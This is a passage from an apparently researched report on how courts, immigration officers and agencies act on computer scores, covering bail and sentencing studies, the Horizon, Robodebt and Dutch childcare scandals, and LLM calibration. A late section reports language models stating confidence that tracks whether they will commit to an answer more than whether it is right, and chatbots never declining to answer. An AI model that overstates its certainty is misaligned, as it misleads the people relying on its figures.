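This fits poorly with the theory of cover, because the legislature's advice was still in force in 2016 and a judge could still have pointed to it. Perhaps judges found that it protected them less than they had hoped when a released defendant got into the news, or noticed that nobody was checking how often they departed from it. Kentucky also stopped using the 2011 checklist in the middle of the period, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Albright's data end in June 2013, so the 30 to 40% figure describes the first two years of a reform that later lost much of its effect.

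### Copying errors in Maryland

Judges in Kentucky received the advice the legislature intended, but judges in Maryland sometimes received recommendations that were wrong, which makes Maryland a harder test. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, studied the state's sentencing worksheets. These are paper forms, not computer output, but they work like a simple risk score. A lawyer or probation agent scores the offence and the offender separately, finds the matching cell in a grid and writes down its range of months. The judge sees the range and may ignore it. Maryland did not require judges to justify a departure, and fewer than half of sentences fell within the range.

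The three researchers recalculated 17,052 worksheets for men aged 18 to 35 sentenced on a single count between 2001 and 2004, and found that one in ten was wrong. In 1,588 cases someone had miscopied the range from the grid, in 100 someone had copied the wrong seriousness rating for the crime, and in only 26 had someone added up the points incorrectly. The average correct recommendation was 45 months. Recommendations that were too low were off by 17.6 months on average, and those that were too high by 27.4.

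A clerical error carries no information about the offender, so if it changes the sentence, the number itself caused the change. The table shows how many days the sentence rose or fell for each month of error on the worksheet.

| Offence | Each correct month | Each month added by mistake | Each month left out by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 11.8 days | about 6 days | about 6 days |
| Violence | 21.5 days | 12.6 days | 21.7 days |
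| Property | about 13 days | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

If the worksheet's recommendation was mistakenly a year too low, a violent offender's sentence would be about 260 days shorter and a drug offender's about 70 days shorter. In violent cases, judges followed recommendations that were too low as closely as correct ones. In drug cases, they gave errors about half the weight of correct figures, so something in the file, or their own sense of a normal sentence, limited the effect of the errors.

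Bushway and colleagues attribute the result for property crime to experience. Maryland's circuit judges have often served in the lower courts, where property cases make up much of the work, and a judge who has sentenced hundreds of thieves knows the usual sentence without looking it up. Violent cases are rarer and harder, with a sentencing grid of 120 cells, compared with 48 for property and 56 for drugs, and a worksheet that requires more facts about the crime.

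The explanation is plausible, but the support for it is mixed. The researchers tested directly whether errors mattered less in places that had seen more cases of the same kind. The estimates were in the expected direction but imprecise for recommendations that were too low, and showed no such pattern for those that were too high. The estimates for property crime are also too imprecise to rule out that judges responded fully to recommendations that were too low.

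The apparent errors may have come from plea bargains. If the prosecution and defence privately agreed on a sentence, they could have written a range on the form to match it, and the sentence would then follow the error because both came from the bargain. In drug cases, plea bargains were associated with recommendations that were too high. Bushway and colleagues tried to rule out a statistical fluke by assigning made-up errors to a random set of correct worksheets. Judges gave these about the same weight as the rest of the recommendation, whereas they had discounted most of the real errors. This supports the method, but it can't show what the lawyers agreed in private.

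The lopsided response in violent cases resembles Kentucky's. Judges followed errors towards leniency in full but errors towards severity only by half, as one would expect if a low official figure makes it safer to be lenient. The researchers suggest that judges and others are reluctant to go along with a sentence that looks too long. Both explanations are uncertain because the difference disappeared in cases that ended in a plea bargain.

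Maryland prisoners may serve less than their full sentence because a parole board can release them early. Bushway and colleagues also knew the time served for 8,184 sentences. In drug cases, each month mistakenly added to the recommended sentence led to about three extra days in prison, compared with five for a correct month. The mistakes increased time served only by lengthening the sentence. For violent and property crimes, they had no detectable effect on time served. In violent cases, boards may have offset the mistakes by around three days per month of error, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish this. Boards know how prisoners have behaved and which programmes they have joined, so they had much more information than the range in the sentencing grid.

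### The option that disappeared

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people the government wants to deport. Since 2013, its officers nationwide have entered each person's details into the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that rates danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high and recommends what to do. The officer agrees or disagrees, and a supervisor decides. At first, the program could recommend detention without bond, detention with bond, release, or referral to the supervisor.

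ICE then removed bond from the possible recommendations in about February 2015 and release in about June 2017, according to a court declaration filed by the NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties organisation in New York. The government said it had removed "release" to bring the process into line with President Trump's executive order on immigration, as Defense One (2018) reported, and did not cite new evidence about risk.

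Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after 5 June 2017, the day the risk assessment software changed. People arrested in one week are much like people arrested in the next, so a sudden change in decisions is probably due to the software. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The software now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, and officers disagreed with it only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who tried to release someone.

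This experiment is less controlled than Kentucky's. The same update changed how the program scored flight risk and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so Hausman could not measure how much of the fall came from removing the option to recommend release. While the program still had that option, officers overrode its release recommendations well over half the time, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

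### Did the software lead or follow?

Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, analysed 33,413 cases from ICE's New York field office. In February 2017, the new Secretary of Homeland Security told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever a person's record. At that time, supervisors were overriding the recommendation of ICE's risk-assessment program in about 15% of cases where it rated the person a low danger to the public. By May, the rate was almost 40%. In June, the program stopped recommending release, and overrides quickly fell because there was little left to override.

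In New York, then, staff had adopted the policy months before anyone wrote it into the software. This does not refute Hausman's finding, because a shift that had been building since February would not by itself cause a sharp drop in the first week of June, and his data cover more than one office. The two findings fit together if the update stopped releases among officers who had not yet changed their habits. But the whole fall in releases during 2017 can't be attributed to the program.

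The earlier removal of bond had a more complete effect. The New York office set bond in 559 of 3,920 cases in 2014 and in one of 1,525 in 2016, although the law still allowed officers to offer it. Here too, the government had changed its priorities at about the same time to focus on detaining people who had recently entered the country, so the program was one part of a wider policy.

Officers also influenced the program. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million of its assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of it. Officers disagreed more often when the program rated someone low risk than when it rated someone high risk. Managers treated disagreement as a fault in the program, and kept adding, deleting and reweighting factors to reduce it. The disagreement rate still changed for reasons unrelated to the software, rising from about 4% to almost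 14% as the 2016 presidential election approached.

If an agency rewrites its tool whenever staff reject the results, staff will seem very obedient in the decision log, but the low override rate will partly reflect how far the agency has changed the tool to match their opinions. Koulish and Evans say that ICE judged the program's success by this rate.

### Overruling a better forecaster

In the cases so far, the numbers had more influence than they deserved. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports the opposite problem in a large city on the American east coast, where bail judges often rejected a recommendation they would have done better to follow.

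The study tested whether a judge who overrules the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the algorithm would have made alone. Comparing raw results would be unfair, because a stricter judge releases fewer people and so sees fewer missed court dates and arrests. The study therefore held the number of releases fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, it estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

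The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows whether those people would have committed misconduct if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of people. As an invented example, if judges who release 70% of defendants below a certain score see misconduct in 10% of those they release, judges who release 80% see 11%, and judges who release 90% see 12%, then releasing everybody below that score would probably lead to about 13%.

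Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Across the court, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. These results strongly support Meehl's side of the argument. They also contradict any simple claim that people defer to a machine's number, because these judges had an accurate score in front of them and frequently ignored it.

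The judges gave the algorithm's recommendations some weight, since release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. They followed the algorithm in some cases and overruled it in others, and most could not tell when they should overrule it.

One judge in ten did better than the algorithm. These judges were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Letting every judge overrule the algorithm would produce worse results on average than making them all follow it, but making them all follow it would lose what the better judges know.

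The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. That arrest was not useful evidence about the person now in front of them. Angelova and colleagues regard this as overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that it may show fear of blame, since a judge's leniency draws closer scrutiny after such a case. This is the closest these studies come to measuring exposure, though a frightened politician would behave in the same way.

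Judges could look unskilled in this comparison if they were pursuing a goal other than the court's legal aim, such as keeping parents with their children. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the researchers found similar results across defendants' race, age, education and charges, and for each type of misconduct.

### Ignoring the score, or quoting it

Averages across a court hide large differences between judges. The American Constitution Society (2018), a lawyers' organisation, reported that some judges follow a risk tool's recommendations most of the time and others only rarely. In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan reached a similar conclusion about sentencing. They also surveyed judges, who disagreed about whether such tools should be used in sentencing at all.

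Interviews help to explain why. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss spoke to 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new tool, backed by statute, for predicting reoffending at sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it. The state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool after years of opposition, counties had their own customs about which reports judges read before sentencing, and the information often did not reach the judges in a usable form. Pruss found little sign that the judges feared or distrusted machines.

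In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), Sino Esthappan studied judges in large urban courts, where heavy caseloads leave little time for each defendant. The judges used risk scores selectively and sometimes cited a score to justify a decision they already wanted to make, which Boswell calls substantiating. This suggests a form of cover that Albright's theory allows but does not require, in which the recommendation may free judges to do what they privately preferred. A reform would then work best on judges who were already partly willing.

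Interviews have the opposite weakness from court data, because people are bad at identifying what influences them. A judge also has reasons to tell an interviewer that no formula makes the decisions. Kentucky's judges might well have said the same in the summer of 2011, when their decisions were changing.

### Where a number is hard to resist

The Maryland results suggest that officials are less likely to accept a wrong score when they know the work well. Judges there followed mistaken recommendations in violent cases but apparently not in the property cases they knew best. The same idea would explain why parole boards, which had fresh information about each prisoner, gave the worksheet so little attention. It implies that new officials, and experienced ones with unusual cases, are the most likely to accept a wrong score.

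Exposure to blame is an imperfect guide to which recommendations officials will follow. If officials mainly feared being blamed when someone they released reoffended, they would follow advice to detain and resist advice to release. ICE officers did this. Judges in another study that Hausman cites did so more mildly, overriding 57% of recommendations to divert an offender from prison or jail but only 27% of recommendations against it. In a third case he cites, however, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. Blame can't be pushing all these officials in the same direction. Where courts strongly expect release, detention may be the choice that judges have to defend. If so, the direction of the pressure depends on local politics and has to be determined for each place.

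Supervision seems to matter most. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never overrode advice to detain, and he points out that ICE officers answer to superiors, whereas judges are independent. Kentucky's legislature could not discipline judges who ignored its recommendations, and the judges gradually returned to their old practices. ICE managers could overrule an officer the same day, and did. Hausman compares this with New York, where police commanders began requiring extra paperwork for each street stop. Officers then stopped fewer people and found contraband on a larger share of them. Since no algorithm was involved, this suggests that some apparent deference to machines is obedience to supervisors.

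## Official inquiries into wrong computer outputs that were believed

Court and detention records show what officials did with a number but seldom what they knew about it. Public inquiries can make organisations hand over emails, minutes and draft legal advice, so they can find out who knew that a computer's output was wrong and what happened when that person spoke up. Three recent sets of inquiries dealt with demands for money that computers had helped to produce. The demands were made to people running British post offices, Australians who had claimed benefits, and Dutch parents. The British inquiry is the largest, with 226 days of hearings and 298 witnesses (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

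### A shortfall with no money missing

Most British post offices are small businesses run by subpostmasters, who are contractors and not employees. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon kept a running total of the cash and stock that each branch should have. The subpostmaster counted what was there, and if the count came to less, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference.

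Software faults could make Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. The High Court's 2019 judgment on the system describes a case at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. The subpostmaster was moving £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch when the screen froze. She pressed Enter several times and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so its records showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000. Fujitsu then found 112 cases of the same duplication over five years.

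Horizon required subpostmasters to accept the accounts before they could go on trading, even if they thought the figure was wrong. They could pay the difference, agree to owe it, or commit a crime by entering a count they knew to be false. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000 and followed the instructions, and the shortfall doubled. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft.

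The Post Office could prosecute without the police or the state prosecution service. According to Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* gives an average of six convictions a year before Horizon and an increase of 766%, which implies about 52 a year afterwards. The increase could have meant that subpostmasters had suddenly become much less honest or that the new system was at fault, but the Post Office acted as if the system were catching thieves whom the old accounts had missed.

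The Post Office also argued that Horizon handled huge numbers of transactions without trouble. This was correct, but it is little help in judging whether a given shortfall was real. Suppose 12,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one account out of every 2,000. Horizon would be right 99.95% of the time and still produce 72 false shortfalls a year. If theft and carelessness caused another 72, half of the shortfalls would be false. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to a "high risk" flag when true cases are rare.

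### Who knew about the faults

Fujitsu's engineers kept records of Horizon's bugs. Some of them could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years. Subpostmasters did not have the records, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that they also lacked the computing and forensic accounting skills to find the faults themselves.

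In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra for stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her lawyers hired a computer expert and repeatedly asked for data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, but received only part of it. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, testified about the system for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had known of bugs and had not told the courts about them. The Post Office then largely stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence, but people already convicted did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020.

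In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause false shortfalls and had done so. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had treated a shortfall in an unreliable system as "an incontrovertible loss" and left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred. In May 2024, after a television drama had made the scandal famous, Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute.

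The first volume of the inquiry's report covers the harm and the compensation. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* summarises the inquiry's finding of a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what had happened to them. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* states that over £1.2 billion had been paid to 9,100 people by that point.

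### Presuming that the computer worked

Many campaigners blame a change in the law of evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer's statement as evidence only if the party using it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse had made the statement inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document.

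In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, consulted on dropping this requirement. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office's lawyers supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The Commission recommended repeal in 1997. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000, as the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

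Without section 69, the courts relied on a common-law presumption. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, quotes the classic version, that "mechanical instruments" were in order unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant who shows that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden back to the prosecution.

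A defendant therefore needed evidence of a fault, and that evidence was in Fujitsu's files. Without it, her request for the files looked like a speculative search for evidence. The retired barrister Stephen Mason, a specialist in electronic evidence, has criticised the Law Commission for reasoning from breath-test devices (Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*). The comparison is poor because police can test a breathalyser against a sample of known strength, whereas a network of thousands of branches may fail at one branch for a few seconds and work perfectly when tested.

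It is less clear than campaigners suggest how much the legal presumption that computers are reliable contributed. Nick Wallis, a journalist who has followed the cases for years, writes in *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on his Post Office Scandal website, that to the best of his knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case, although others argue that it effectively reversed the burden of proof. Section 69 was not a demanding test either. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working, so a Fujitsu engineer's statement would probably have satisfied the test.

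The best evidence on whether section 69 protected people comes from Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s, when the section was still in force. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that a group sees a "clear case" that convictions based on Capture are unsafe. By mid-November 2026, three of these convictions had gone to the Court of Appeal, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. If the court quashes them, it will show that the stricter rule in section 69 did not protect people either. Repealing it probably made prosecutions easier, but the failure to disclose known bugs did more damage, and the law already required prosecutors to disclose them.

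### What Britain had decided by the end of 2026

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of a fraud-detection program, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed to exclude breathalyser readouts, which come from the kind of machine the Commission is said to have based its reasoning on.

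In February 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to move faster by proposing to bring back section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). That month a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* described this as a hint that the presumption might be dropped.

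On 10 March Baroness Chakrabarti moved a revised amendment to abolish the presumption that computers work correctly. It would have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot cited France, Germany and India as evidence that courts could still function if prosecutors had to prove every computer reliable. According to a letter from the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German systems must pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory procedure.

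Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot had met Levitt and believed that she meant to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. One complaint in the debate was that this approach would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming computers reliable (Parallel Parliament). The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

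The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, had no item on computer evidence at its June meeting. Its *Minutes* (2026) record its view that rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The same reasoning suggests that rules could make it easier to challenge a computer's output but could not abolish the presumption. The committee had further meetings planned for July and October, so it may still make a rule. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". As far as the public record shows, the presumption still applied in December 2026.

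It also remained unclear who was responsible. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest of the report could not appear before September 2026 and would probably be later, and that the police were waiting for it before recommending charges. On 30 November the police said they were focusing on 15 suspects. According to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, and campaigners were still complaining about delays in reviewing those cases.

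### Robodebt: a year's wages divided by 26

Australia pays unemployment benefit every two weeks, and the amount depends on what the claimant earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually holds a total for the year. From 2015 the government compared tax and benefit records automatically, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. If the claimant did not explain a mismatch, the system spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights.

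A person might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, stop working, and claim benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income. If the tax record gives the whole year as the period of employment, the calculated income is A$13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight.

| | First half, working | Second half, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What the person earned each fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumed | A$500 | A$500 |

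Under the 2016 rules for Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, a single person could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing any of the payment. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. A fortnightly income of A$500 cut it by 0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 246 = A$222.60. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate an overpayment of about A$2,894 for a person who had been paid the right amount, and the department often added a 10% penalty.

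The division and the A$13,000 total are correct, but the law required the person's actual earnings in each fortnight, which an average gives only if the person earned the same amount all year. In the terms used for risk scores, the calculation was perfectly reliable but not valid.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that in late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned officials that deciding entitlement from averaged income was not consistent with the legislation. The proposal sent to the Cabinet in early 2015 did not explain that the scheme would use averaging or that it needed a change in the law. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister and later prime minister,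 had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

Later warnings did not stop the use of averaging either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the question did not go to a higher court, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other claimants could not cite the ruling. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful in most cases, and the department left it as a draft.

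Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch usually asked employers for pay records, which was slow. The scheme instead sent the claimant a letter, and the Commission found that this in effect made people disprove the debt, although the law did not require them to. A claimant might need payslips from several years earlier, from an employer that no longer existed. If she could not find them, the scheme used the average as evidence that she owed the debt.

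Officials kept the scheme going partly because the government's budget forecasts counted on it to save more than A$1 billion. It ended in the courts, where Deanna Amato challenged her debt with the help of a legal aid service. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

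### The Dutch childcare benefits

Dutch parents receive a childcare benefit in advance and have to pay part of the cost themselves. For years, parents who could not prove that they had paid their whole share, or whose papers lacked a signature, had to return the entire year's benefit. If childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered 90% of it, and a parent could prove only €800 of her €1,000 share, the tax authority reclaimed the full €9,000. A proportionate rule would have given her 90% of the €9,800 actually paid, or €8,820, and reclaimed €180.

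In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a model to help decide which childcare benefit applications to check. The model learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials who did the checks could not see why an application had scored highly.

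Officials, not the model, turned a missing €200 into a debt of €9,000 by reading the law as all or nothing, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could prevent them from repaying in affordable instalments. The cases that first exposed the scandal began when a fraud team picked out a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped payments to about 300 families. These families were treated the same way, although the investigation did not depend on the model.

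In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the judges. The government resigned the next month. Here too an insider had warned of the problem. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in 2017 that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the public learned of it only in 2020. The national ombudsman had also criticised the authority's treatment of these families in 2017.

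The model still did harm by making some parents more likely than others to face a ruinous rule, partly because of their nationality. But choosing parents at random would have left the rule as it was, whereas under a proportionate rule most of the parents who were ruined would have faced only small bills.

### What the cases have in common

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
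| Type of system | Bookkeeping | Simple arithmetic | Model that learned from past cases |
| What it produced | The amount missing | The amount owed | A list of people to check |
| Main fault | Bugs, and undisclosed evidence of them | Wrong method for the law | Harsh rule, and nationality as a risk factor |
| Early warning inside | Fujitsu's bug records, Clarke's advice | Department lawyers | Palmen's memo |
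| What ended it | Group lawsuit | Test case | Press and parliament, then the courts |

Only the Dutch system was AI in the usual sense, and it had the least effect on the size of the debt. In all three countries, people who received a demand had to disprove it, but the records that could have helped them belonged to someone else or no longer existed. Dutch parents often did not know which document was missing.

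These cases fit the prediction that institutions can keep trusting a machine's number after its errors become known. In each case, specialists with relevant expertise but no power over the decision warned the organisation of a serious problem, and the demands or convictions still stood for years. A wish to avoid blame probably explains part of this, since accepting the warning would have meant admitting that earlier demands were wrong.

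These inquiries are weaker evidence that people were in awe of computers. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it kept the money it recovered. The Australian government wanted savings, and the Dutch government wanted to look tough on fraud. Institutions with those motives might have believed a clerk's figure just as readily, and the Dutch authority was equally harsh in Eindhoven without using a score. The computer seems to have mattered most because it made demands easy to issue. A department that has to write to each employer will check fewer people than one that can generate a letter automatically.

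### What an inquiry cannot find

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so the cases they cover, like those in historians' archives, are not a representative sample. They do not investigate a payroll system that has paid everybody correctly for 20 years, although its users trust it just as much as the Post Office trusted Horizon. Readers can learn from inquiry reports how misplaced trust survives, but not how often trusted outputs are right, or whether trust is misplaced more often with computers than with paper files and human judgement.

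Knowing the outcome also makes a warning look clearer than it did when it arrived. Palmen's memo and the Australian lawyers' advice are easy to recognise as important now, but large organisations receive many warnings, some of them mistaken. Inquiries rarely count the mistaken ones, so they cannot establish how hard it would have been for an official to tell them apart. This difficulty excuses the Post Office less than the others, because Clarke's advice was specific and led the Post Office to change how it handled new cases.

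Inquiries can seldom measure how accurate the alternative to a computer system was. Nobody has established how many of the subpostmasters convicted before the Post Office introduced Horizon, mostly on the evidence of older accounts, were innocent.

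## Institutions now using AI-produced probabilities and scores

Horizon and Robodebt produced sums of money, and auditors or judges could eventually show that a sum was wrong. Many newer systems produce a probability or a rating instead, and a language model will give one for almost any question. Police forces, universities and armies already act on these figures. How much weight they deserve depends first on their accuracy.

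### Where a language model's percentage comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every possible next one. On a multiple-choice question, these internal probabilities might be 60% for answer B, 25% for C and the rest for A and D. If a user then asks how sure it is, the model writes new text, such as "95%", and nothing in the mechanism makes that figure match the 60%. Most offices see only the written figure, because many suppliers do not reveal the internal one.

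*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested what a model's written confidence rating measures. The model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it received its own answer again and either sent it to an imaginary user or replaced it with "I don't know". The study used the AUC, here the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one.

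For models that answer without working through the problem first, the internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. The confidence scores the models wrote had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.68. Across eight models, the written scores predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 on average. The internal probabilities showed no such gap. Gemma 4's written score was 100 out of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one benchmark.

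A model that rates its answers honestly could also produce such a gap. If it sends every answer it rates above 60, its ratings will predict perfectly which answers it sends but only roughly which are right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the written confidence explained by the internal probabilities. The remainder still predicted which answers the model would stand by, with a typical AUC of 0.64, but did no better than chance at predicting which were right. So part of the written confidence seems unrelated to correctness.

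This test assumes that the internal probabilities capture most of the information a model has about its own accuracy. That is less true of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In four of seven comparisons with such models, the written figure predicted correctness better than the internal probabilities did.

### How far off the figures are

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that the stated confidence of reasoning models was better calibrated than that of ordinary versions of the same models in 33 of 36 settings. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

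| Model family | Easier trivia, ordinary | Easier trivia, reasoning | Harder trivia, ordinary | Harder trivia, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 29.7 | 19.5 |
| GLM-4 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 24.6 | 20.9 |
| EXAONE | 13.0 | 10.4 | 30.2 | 28.8 |

Two of the reasoning models were almost perfectly calibrated on the easier questions. On the harder ones, which the models got right about half the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy was still about 20 to 29 points. An office that tests its tool on routine cases may therefore overestimate how well calibrated it is on harder ones.

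The wording of an answer can also mislead. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) rated how decisive the language of reasoning models sounded and compared the ratings with three estimates of the models' internal confidence. On a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time, but its language scored 0.55 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. The three estimates of its internal confidence ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, so even specialists with full access to a model can disagree about how confident it is.

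*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors of up to 44% in the commercial models it examined. It also describes a test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer. All these models predate those on sale in late 2026, so the size of the errors will have changed.

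Asking AI models for words instead of percentages, as intelligence agencies do with their analysts, does not remove the difficulty, because models and people can interpret the same word differently. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), 19 models put "possible" at 51 out of 100 on average, while people in earlier studies put it at about 37.

### AI forecasters and the best human forecasters

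A percentage that a chatbot gives on request is different from a forecast by a system built for forecasting. Forecasting systems search for current information, run several models and combine the results, and have improved very fast.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. ForecastBench, the institute's test, uses some questions about data series such as share prices and others from prediction platforms. On the platform questions, a system from Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

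The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the forecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals. It also suspects that the systems copy market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked this against the leaderboard in August. Of the forecasters with enough resolved platform questions, 442 did worse than the market price they were shown, and none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so they may have scored about the same on these questions partly because both stayed near the price.

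The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids using an old baseline by having ten professional forecasters compete against bots each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the ten best bots' scores against the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
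| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, at −12.1. An institution that picks an AI forecaster without checking its record could easily get one of the weak ones.

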